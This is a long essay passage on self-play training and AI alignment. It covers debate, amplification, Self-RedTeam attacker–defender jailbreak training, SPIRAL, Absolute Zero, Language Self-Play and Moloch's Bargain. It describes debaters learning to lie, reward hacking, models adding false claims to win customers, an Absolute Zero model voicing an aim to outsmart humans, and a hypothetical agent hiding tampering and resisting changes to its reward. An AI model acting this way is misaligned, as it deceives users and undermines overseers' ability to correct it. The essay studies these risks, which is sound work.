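Irving and colleagues listed many ways debate could fail. A judge who already believes something false may not change their mind, however good the argument against it. In a debate about a long proof, a debater might hide a flaw in a step that looks logical. Some questions depend on weighing many pieces of evidence together, which is hard in a debate that follows one line of argument.

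Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Both debaters might become honest and then, with no lies to practise on, forget how to expose them, so that one could start lying again and win. The proposal needs the debaters to remain opponents because the judge has no independent way to recognise honesty. If both were rewarded for being honest, they could learn to tell matching lies.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and his co-authors asked whether lying is still harder than telling the truth when the facts are difficult to check, and whether people could judge debaters much better than themselves at persuasion and deception. The PSPACE result has a different weakness. It puts no limit on the debaters' computation, so an honest debater might need an impossible amount to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses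 this weakness by describing games in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computation is limited. This holds only for questions with a suitable set of debating rules, and it assumes a judge that applies them exactly.

Irving and colleagues also worried that debate would have to compete with the kind of self-play that people feared. They thought self-play in a simulated world "only weakly related to human goals" might produce complex behaviour much faster than asking people questions, even if it was unsafe. A developer in a hurry would then have a reason to choose the simulation over debate.

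### AlphaGo Zero as a model for supervision

Debate grew out of an attempt to understand an earlier proposal by Paul Christiano, one of debate's three authors. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he compared his scheme for training AI systems with AlphaGo Zero, which learns through the same loop of search and imitation as AlphaZero. In Christiano's scheme, a person helped by copies of the current AI system replaces the search.

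Suppose the person can only add two numbers at a time, and a model learns to do this by imitation. To add four numbers, the person splits them into two pairs, gives each pair to a copy of the model and adds the results. The model then learns to add four numbers directly, and the person uses copies of it to add eight. After ten rounds, the model can add 1,024 numbers, although nobody showed it more than one simple step at a time. Christiano hoped that the same method would work for questions too hard for any person to answer, with a person still guiding every step. He wrote that if powerful AI systems happened to look like AlphaGo Zero, this might get us "much of the way to an aligned AI".

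The comparison is less exact when it comes to mistakes. Suppose the model makes a new mistake in 1% of its answers each time it learns to imitate the person, and any mistake ruins the final sum. An answer after $n$ rounds is then correct with probability

$$0.99^{\,2^n-1},$$

because each answer depends on two answers from the round before. This is about 73% after five rounds and almost zero after ten. AlphaGo Zero also learns from who actually won, which corrects bad guesses, but a hard question about medicine or policy may have no such result to learn from. A commenter on Christiano's post called making the imitation step safe the hardest part of the scheme.

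Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different objection in an essay published by MIRI, which he co-founded. He argued that a system made of well-intentioned parts can still do harm, because each part might carry out one step of a powerful calculation without understanding what the whole calculation was for.

Christiano's scheme also doesn't need competition, since its loop of improving a guess and then imitating the improvement works in single-player games. Irving and colleagues suggested adding competition by training the part that asks the smaller questions so that it looks for inconsistencies in the answers, which would bring the scheme closer to debate.

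### What happened when models trained to debate

For several years, the evidence on debate came mostly from people debating one another or from language models not trained to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a fairly small model to debate questions about short stories. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge could see only the passages they quoted. The judge was another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human judgements of earlier debates.

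In each debate, one copy defended the right answer and the other defended a tempting wrong one. At each of its turns, the debater in training produced two speeches. The program played out the rest of the debate from each speech, recorded the judge's final confidence in that debater's side, and trained the model to prefer the speech that led to higher confidence. The judge never received the right answers during this process.

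The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions, while the version that had only imitated earlier debates won 31%. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when both debaters were fully trained. The gain was small but statistically significant, and it occurred even though the training had rewarded only winning.

The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a model argues for one assigned answer without an opponent. Training made the consultants more persuasive but didn't make the judge more accurate. Debaters learned to quote almost twice as much from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' skill also carried over to a different judge much better than the consultants' did, which suggests that the debaters had learned to make better arguments and not just to exploit one judge's habits.

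However, most of the benefit seems to come from the judge seeing evidence for both sides, rather than from debaters refuting each other's lies. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 75% when it read arguments from two consultants who never saw each other's. Debates with one round, which left no room for replies, worked just as well as debates with two. Seeing evidence for both sides is useful, but these results leave the central claim about lies largely untested.

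The results may also depend on the task. Arnesen and colleagues note that Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in an experiment without debate training, found that debate helped with reading comprehension but not with other kinds of question. The judge can easily check a quotation from a story, and so can trust it without trusting the debater, but has no comparable evidence in a dispute about difficult reasoning.

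### One model as attacker and defender

Developers can also use self-play to make language models refuse harmful requests. Usually, one team collects requests that get past a model's safeguards, and another trains the model to refuse them. The model learns to resist known attacks but may remain vulnerable to new ones.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The model first rewrites a request, as the attacker, to make it harder to recognise as harmful or harmless, and then answers it as the defender. Another language model judges whether the request and answer were harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender earns reward for safe answers and for helping with harmless requests, and the attacker earns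 the opposite reward.

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives no answer that the judge would score as harmful. Suppose the judge scores every answer between −1 and 1, with harmful answers below 0 and a plain refusal at exactly 0. If the defender gave a harmful answer to even one request, the attacker could send that request every time and keep the defender's score below 0. The defender could then do better by always refusing, so it would not be at equilibrium.

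In practice, the method made the model considerably safer. On WildJailbreak, a test that includes disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for a model trained only against a fixed set of attacks. Liu and colleagues report this in their summary as a 65.5% improvement. But the self-play model had also trained on ordinary conversation, and the other model had not. When a model trained on fixed attacks was given the same conversation training, attacks succeeded 43.2% of the time, so the reduction due to self-play was closer to 44%. The gains on several other tests were smaller.

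The model trained against fixed attacks soon became nearly perfect at resisting those attacks, but it did much worse on new ones. The attackers in self-play also kept finding more varied attacks, whereas an attacker facing a fixed defender came to rely on a few. These results support the idea that models learn more from a changing opponent than from a fixed one.

However, the self-play model helped with 80.6% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 89.4% for the better model trained on fixed attacks. It also followed detailed instructions less well than the model the researchers started with. A model can also look safe by refusing too much. A version that couldn't reason privately before answering let through only 6.2% of attacks on WildJailbreak, but it helped with just 47% of the harmless requests.

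The guarantee applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, and nothing in the experiment shows that it did. A new adversary could still beat KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence. The game that Liu and colleagues used also differs from the one in the proof, because it scores refusals of harmful and harmless requests differently.

Even at a perfect equilibrium, "safe" would mean only that the judge rated the defender's answers as harmless. If the judge misses a certain kind of harmful answer, the defender is not penalised for giving it and the attacker is not rewarded for eliciting it. Both could therefore become extremely skilled without correcting the judge's mistakes.

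### When lying pays

Debate has a similar weakness on questions that the judge tends to get wrong. In the original proposal, the debaters can choose which answers to defend. If both tell the truth, each wins half the time. If the judge prefers the truth to the most convincing lie with probability $p$, a debater that switches to that lie wins with probability $1-p$. Lying therefore improves its chance of winning whenever $p$ is below 1/2.

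A judge can be right most of the time and still reward lying. Suppose a judge prefers the truth 90% of the time on 80 questions but only 40% of the time on 20 harder ones, for an overall accuracy of 80%. A debater that can recognise the 20 harder questions will lie on them, because lying there wins 60% of the time against an honest opponent, and will tell the truth on the rest. Self-play would then train both debaters to lie on the questions where people most need help.

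Better debaters might also make the truth more convincing and raise $p$, as seems to have happened with the short stories. Whether they do depends partly on the judge. Before Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

In Go, the rules determine who has won and no argument can change the score, which makes the contest an excellent way to train a Go player. The computer running Ngo's simulated world could count food just as reliably, but an accurate count wouldn't make the agents safe, because nobody cares how much virtual food they gather. Debate rewards something much closer to what people want, but it relies on a judge who can be wrong.

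Irving and colleagues suggested that it might be enough to know which questions people can't judge reliably and not trust debates about them. Researchers can look for such questions by holding debates where they already know the answer, as Arnesen and colleagues did. Finding them becomes harder when the debaters know more than anyone who could check them.

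## What changes when the agent starts from a language model

An agent trained only by self-play would have to learn what a customer is before anyone could tell it not to cheat customers. A language model's training text already includes many examples of customers, prices and fraud. Leike and Altman both pointed to this kind of difference when they explained why language models seemed safer to them than agents trained on games.

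### What the training text supplies

Pretraining text contains a great deal about what people want from one another. Suppose a story describes a shopkeeper who turns a vase to hide a crack from the buyer. To predict the next page well, a model needs some grasp of why the buyer will be angry when she gets home. The model can learn this without anyone defining cheating for it or rewarding it for honesty.

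When an agent starts from a language model, designers can tell it what they want in words, whereas Langosco and colleagues had to move the coin around to teach their agent that the coin was the goal. An instruction such as "don't hide faults from customers" covers cracked vases, worn tyres and many cases its author never thought of, because the model already has the concept of a fault.

The extra training can also take little computation. When OpenAI made InstructGPT in 2022, fine-tuning the largest version took less than 2% as much as pretraining GPT-3, the model it started from. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

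In Ngo's example of the AI chief executive, a short second phase of training fails because a very long first phase has rewarded the agent for gathering resources. A language model's pretraining is also very long, but it doesn't reward gathering resources or winning, so a short second phase may have much less to undo.

Alex Turner, who helped prove that most reward functions favour keeping options open, came to think that much of the older worry rested on the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), where "x-risk" means a risk to humanity's survival, he wrote that this idea had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking. He thought people who adapt problems from that period to modern networks are likely to go wrong. But he still worried about people turning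 AI models into agents by building extra software around them.

### Knowing what people value without caring about it

A language model can understand honesty without being honest. Its training text includes many lies, so to predict that text well it must be able to continue both a liar's speech and an honest person's. Fine-tuning makes the honest continuation more likely, and further training can make it less likely again.

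How much less likely depends on how hard the training pushes. Many methods reward a model for good results but subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $\pi$ is the new one and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[R(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far the new policy's answers have moved from the original's. If training reaches the best possible policy, the odds of a lie compared with the truth are

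$$\frac{\pi(\text{lie})}{\pi(\text{truth})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{lie})}{\pi_0(\text{truth})}\; e^{(R_{\text{lie}}-R_{\text{truth}})/\beta}.$$

Suppose the original model lies in 1% of its answers and a lie earns 0.2 more reward than the truth. The new model lies about 7% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and about 97% of the time with $\beta = 0.025$. If the original model had lied only once in a million answers, the new model would lie 0.3% of the time with $\beta = 0.025$.

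A good starting point offers some protection, but a large enough reward for lying can overwhelm it. This matters more now than it did for InstructGPT, because developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where software can check the result. Such training can go wrong, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with models that learned to cheat on these tasks.

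The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes expects the protection to disappear with the next kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that failures that seem manageable in language models will "come roaring back", because people write reward functions in code rather than natural language. For example, a program can count a shop's sales but can't check whether they were honest in the sense the owner meant. Byrnes also doubts that using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems will make much difference here.

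People who expect AI to be hard to align can accept that present methods work and still predict that those methods will fail once systems are powerful enough. That may be right, but it is hard to test in advance. If an argument also implies that nobody can train an AI system to do modest, harmless jobs, the fact that people do this every day should count against it.

### Language models that play against themselves

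Researchers have meanwhile brought self-play back to improve models already trained on language. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a tiny poker game called Kuhn Poker, and a simple negotiation game.

One network plays both sides. On each turn it receives the state of the game and a note identifying which player it is, writes some reasoning, and then gives a move. The winner under the game's rules gets +1 and the loser gets −1. Training then makes the winner's reasoning and moves more likely and the loser's less likely.

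The two roles aren't always equal. In noughts and crosses the first player has an advantage, so a win from that side deserves less credit. The program keeps a running average $b$ of the results for each game $G$ and role $p$, and trains on the difference:

$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}.$$

If the first player averages 0.4, subtracting that average makes a win count as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. For the second player, who averages −0.4, a win counts as 1.4 and a loss as −0.6. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning and gave only a move, and their score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. Training that doesn't directly reward readable reasoning can therefore remove it, even though it is one of the advantages of starting from a language model.

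With the correction, playing the games improved Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had been through pretraining but not the usual fine-tuning. Its average score on eight tests of mathematics and other academic subjects rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although none of the games involved test questions. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Playing only poker raised it to 43.4%, so the other two games added little.

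Models with more prior training gained much less. One that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1 went from 60.4% to 61.8%, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 23.9% to 25.9%. Some of the larger gains may come from habits that ordinary fine-tuning would have taught, such as working through a problem in order.

The results here reasonably support Sutskever's argument for equal opponents. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning stopped improving once it had found the opponent's weaknesses to exploit. In self-play, the model kept winning about half its games against a recent version of itself, and its reasoning improved for longer.

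Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to look for particular habits in the models' writing. Late in training, 78% of the game transcripts contained an expected-value calculation, such as working out that matching a bet with the worst card loses two chips while folding loses one. Such calculations also appeared in 28% of the models' solutions to mathematics problems. This shows a written technique carrying over to new problems. The rational actor of economic theory also calculates expected values, but doing so falls well short of having a single set of preferences that guides everything a model does.

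The models also got better at Truth and Deception, a game they hadn't practised. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the original model won 49.6% of the time and the one trained on all three games won 84.0%. Most of this improvement seems to be general competence rather than a learned skill at deception. A model trained only on noughts and crosses, which involves no hidden information or conversation, won 79.9%, and the ordinary fine-tuned version won 75.5% without training on any of the games. The main results measure winning and reasoning, so they don't show whether any of these models became less honest outside the games.

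### Models that set their own problems

Someone still has to invent the games. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed this step by having a language model invent problems as well as solve them. All the problems concern short computer programs, so a computer can check the answers by running the programs.

For example, the model might propose a program that doubles a number and adds one, with 4 as its input. The computer runs it and gets 9. The same model then acts as the solver. In one kind of problem, it is given the program and the 4 and has to predict the 9. In another, it is given the program and the 9 and has to find an input that works. In a third, it is given examples of inputs and outputs with a short description and has to write the program.

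The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of several attempts that the solver gets right:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the solver gets a problem right in two of eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75, and it receives nothing for a problem that the solver always or never gets right. The formula gives the highest reward for a problem that the solver gets right only once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring problems of moderate difficulty. The contest is still not zero-sum, because the proposer gains nothing when the solver fails every attempt.

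The method raised the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on programs. Its coding average rose from 56.6 to 61.6. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-chosen problems. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. The "zero" in the title refers only to this second stage of training, since the models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code.

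A version based on Llama-3.1-8B sometimes produced disturbing text while reasoning. In one passage, its stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and reported several such cases.

These passages are hard to interpret. They come from one model, which might have written similar things before self-play training, so they can't show that self-play was the cause. The wording could also reflect the model's task, which included outsmarting the solver by setting problems it would usually fail, or the many villains in fiction who talk like this. The remark had no reported effect on what the model did. But researchers could notice it only because the model reasoned in English. They could not have seen a similar remark from AlphaZero, whatever its network was computing, because it did not reason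 in words.

Zhao and colleagues blocked programs that used certain sensitive software packages, which protects the computer that runs them. They acknowledged that they hadn't addressed how to manage a self-improving system safely, and said such systems would still need oversight.

### When no program can check the answer

Most requests that people make have no answer that a computer can verify. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, tried self-play on these as well. A single model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, plays a Challenger that writes requests and a Solver that answers them. A reward model, which is a network that estimates how good people would find an answer, scores the result. The Solver tries to raise the score and the Challenger tries to lower it:

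$$\min_{\pi_{\text{Ch}}}\;\max_{\pi_{\text{Sol}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\pi_{\text{Ch}},\,a\sim\pi_{\text{Sol}}}\big[R(q,a)\big].$$

After 500 rounds of training, one of the Challenger's requests was about how Montessori schools differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, one was for a submarine that could reach 100 metres with a single scuba tank for air, and after 1,500, one was for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. Impossible requests effectively lower the Solver's score, but it isn't clear how much can be learned from them. The penalty for moving away from the original model was also important because it kept the Challenger from writing meaningless text.

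Training still failed in some runs. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, even when this was clearly no help. Kuba and colleagues fixed this by having the original model rate every exchange on seven criteria, such as whether the request was clear and the answer useful, and adding the rating to both players' rewards. This meant the game was no longer zero-sum, because both players gained from a sensible exchange. The researchers reported that training could now continue more or less indefinitely.

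The gains were modest. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model, which would win about a third of the time against itself because ties are possible. The self-play model won 40.6% of the time, and a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of requests won 40.9%. Training that second model further with self-play raised its win rate to 43.1%, but self-play without the added rating slightly lowered its win rate.

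Kuba and colleagues measured how well the models answered requests, not how honest or safe they were. The Python answers are still relevant because they show that competition exposed a flaw in the judge during a fairly ordinary training run. Anyone who looked at those answers could see that something was wrong, but people might not notice a Solver that had learned to sound confident when it was guessing. Self-RedTeam did measure safety, but its game rewarded refusing harmful requests.

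### Competing for customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured models' honesty while training them to win in three markets: product sales, election campaigns and social media. The title comes from an essay in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.

In the sales task, training worked as follows.

1. The model reads a real product description and writes two sales pitches, with some private reasoning before each. Its instructions tell it to stay truthful.
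2. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 customers with different biographies. Each customer comments on the two pitches and chooses one.
3. The training program keeps the pitch that most customers prefer and fine-tunes the model to produce it, along with the reasoning that led to it. It discards the other pitch.

A second version, called text feedback, also trains the model to predict the customers' comments, which give some indication of why a pitch won. Of the other two markets, one used biographies of candidates for Congress with simulated voters, and the other used news articles with simulated readers. Each market had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

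El and Zou trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, one Qwen and one Llama. GPT-4o then compared the models' messages with the material they were based on and flagged messages that misrepresented a product or spread disinformation. The table gives the results for text feedback. "Extra wins" is the trained model's win rate against its original version minus 50%, so +5.9 means it won 55.9% of comparisons.

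| Market | Model | Extra wins (points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Some of the falsehoods were small and specific. One pitch described a watch case as made of soft silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. A post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, put the death toll at 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78.

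El and Zou also counted populist language in the election messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts. After training with text feedback, the share of populist messages rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. The share of posts encouraging unsafe behaviour rose from 1.6% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 1.0% to 1.4% for Llama. Across both models, both training methods and all five kinds of harm, harm increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. In the other two, Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training.

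Populism is the most debatable item on the list. El and Zou treat it as a sign of misalignment because it oversimplifies issues and sets groups against one another. But a message can do both without being false, and some candidates would want such a message.

The percentages in the paper's summary make the effect look larger than it is. The reported 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 messages. The reported 57% rise in misrepresentation is roughly five more pitches. The summary also pairs a 6.3-point gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from a different run. In the run with that sales gain, deceptive marketing rose 5.7%. El and Zou repeated the judging three times, which shows how much GPT-4o's verdicts varied, but not how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

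A repeat of the whole experiment used a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, income and similar facts instead of a biography. Every trained model beat its original version, often by more than with the first audience, yet only 13 of the 20 measures of harm got worse. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. If winning required deception, deception should have risen more consistently as the models got better at winning.

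People also preferred pitches from the Llama model trained with text feedback, choosing them over the original model's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated figure. This doesn't show that the falsehoods persuaded them, because a clearer or livelier pitch might have done as well.

### Why this is not self-play

In this experiment, two drafts from the same model compete and an audience picks the winner. Nobody trains an opponent to counter the model's pitches, and the audience doesn't learn from being misled. There is no autocurriculum, so we can't infer from the result what a long contest between improving rivals would produce. The experiment is closer to the problem debate faces when the judge can be wrong.

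The audience was especially easy to mislead because it saw only the messages and not the product description. Suppose a lie raises a pitch's chance of winning from 50% to 60% when nobody checks it, and that customers who catch the lie always choose the other pitch. If they catch it with probability $d$, lying pays when

$$0.6(1-d) > 0.5, \qquad\text{that is, when } d < \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

El and Zou recognise that real users might know enough to punish invented claims, and suggest training on real feedback to find out. A seller's reputation could also discourage such claims over repeated sales, but many buyers would never discover what a watch case was made of.

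The result gives mixed support to the argument about language models. These models had the concept of a false claim and had been instructed not to make one, yet a short period of training on what wins made false claims more common in most cases, which is evidence against relying on instructions alone. Still, more than 90% of the messages in every run passed the check for false claims, so the models didn't become habitual liars. A company that kept training for sales might get more false claims than one pass through 1,024 products produced.

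Some protection came from outside the models. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election task when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on it. They found no similar restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention.

### Learning from experience again

Some researchers think language models are only a stage on the way to something more like AlphaZero. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data is running out in important fields. They also argued that an agent that learns mainly from people can't go far beyond what people know. In their view, future agents would learn mostly from the results of their own actions over months or years, and might come to reason in ways that don't resemble human thought.

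The agents Silver and Sutton proposed would still serve people. If someone wanted to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The person's feedback would adjust how the agent combined these measurements, so a little human judgement could steer a lot of independent learning. Silver and Sutton suggested that such feedback could also correct mistakes. If an agent began turning too much of the world into paper clips, signs of human concern would prompt a change in its reward before it did much damage.

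Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents that have more in common with AlphaZero's successor MuZero than with language models. But he strongly disagrees that anyone already knows, even in outline, how to make such agents follow instructions or care about people.

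In the fitness example, an agent that earns reward when a watch reports more steps could persuade its owner to walk, or it could alter the watch's readings. Feedback would correct the tampering if the owner noticed it, but the agent would then have a reason to hide it. The paper-clip example has the same weakness. It assumes that an agent will let people change its reward, but Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to prevent that. A weak agent would be unable to stop them, so this kind of correction might work for years before it failed.

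A commenter under Byrnes's post was more hopeful, arguing that developers may have to solve most reward hacking before they can build extremely capable agents, because an agent that games its tests doesn't learn to do the job. The commenter leaned towards this view because of experience with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but wasn't certain. Companies have a commercial reason to fix cheating that makes a product useless, but less reason to fix cheating that customers never discover. Even if the commenter is right, the argument doesn't address the goals an agent may acquire from training when its reward is sound.

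Silver has since left DeepMind to try the approach himself. Fortune (2026) reported that he was founding a company, Ineffable Intelligence, and that many people considered him one of the most dogmatic supporters of reinforcement learning. Index Ventures, one of Ineffable's investors, wrote in *The Superlearner* that the company is building a system to discover all knowledge from its own experience, without human data.

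Another investor, the venture capital firm Sequoia, is more explicit. In its announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." The system is meant to start with basic movement, rediscover language, science and mathematics, and then go beyond them. Investors wrote these accounts to explain why they funded the company, so the accounts are evidence of what it intends to do but not of what it can do.

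If the plan worked, it would remove most of the advantages that language models brought. An agent that rediscovered language might not arrive at English, just as separately trained Hanabi players did not arrive at the same meaning for a hint. Its builders could no longer rely on it to know what a customer is or what counts as cheating one. But Huang and Lin also say the agent will learn in "a world built to teach it". The builders could put people in that world, or characters who speak a human language, much as Ngo suggested in 2020. The agent might then have to learn what people mean to get anything done.
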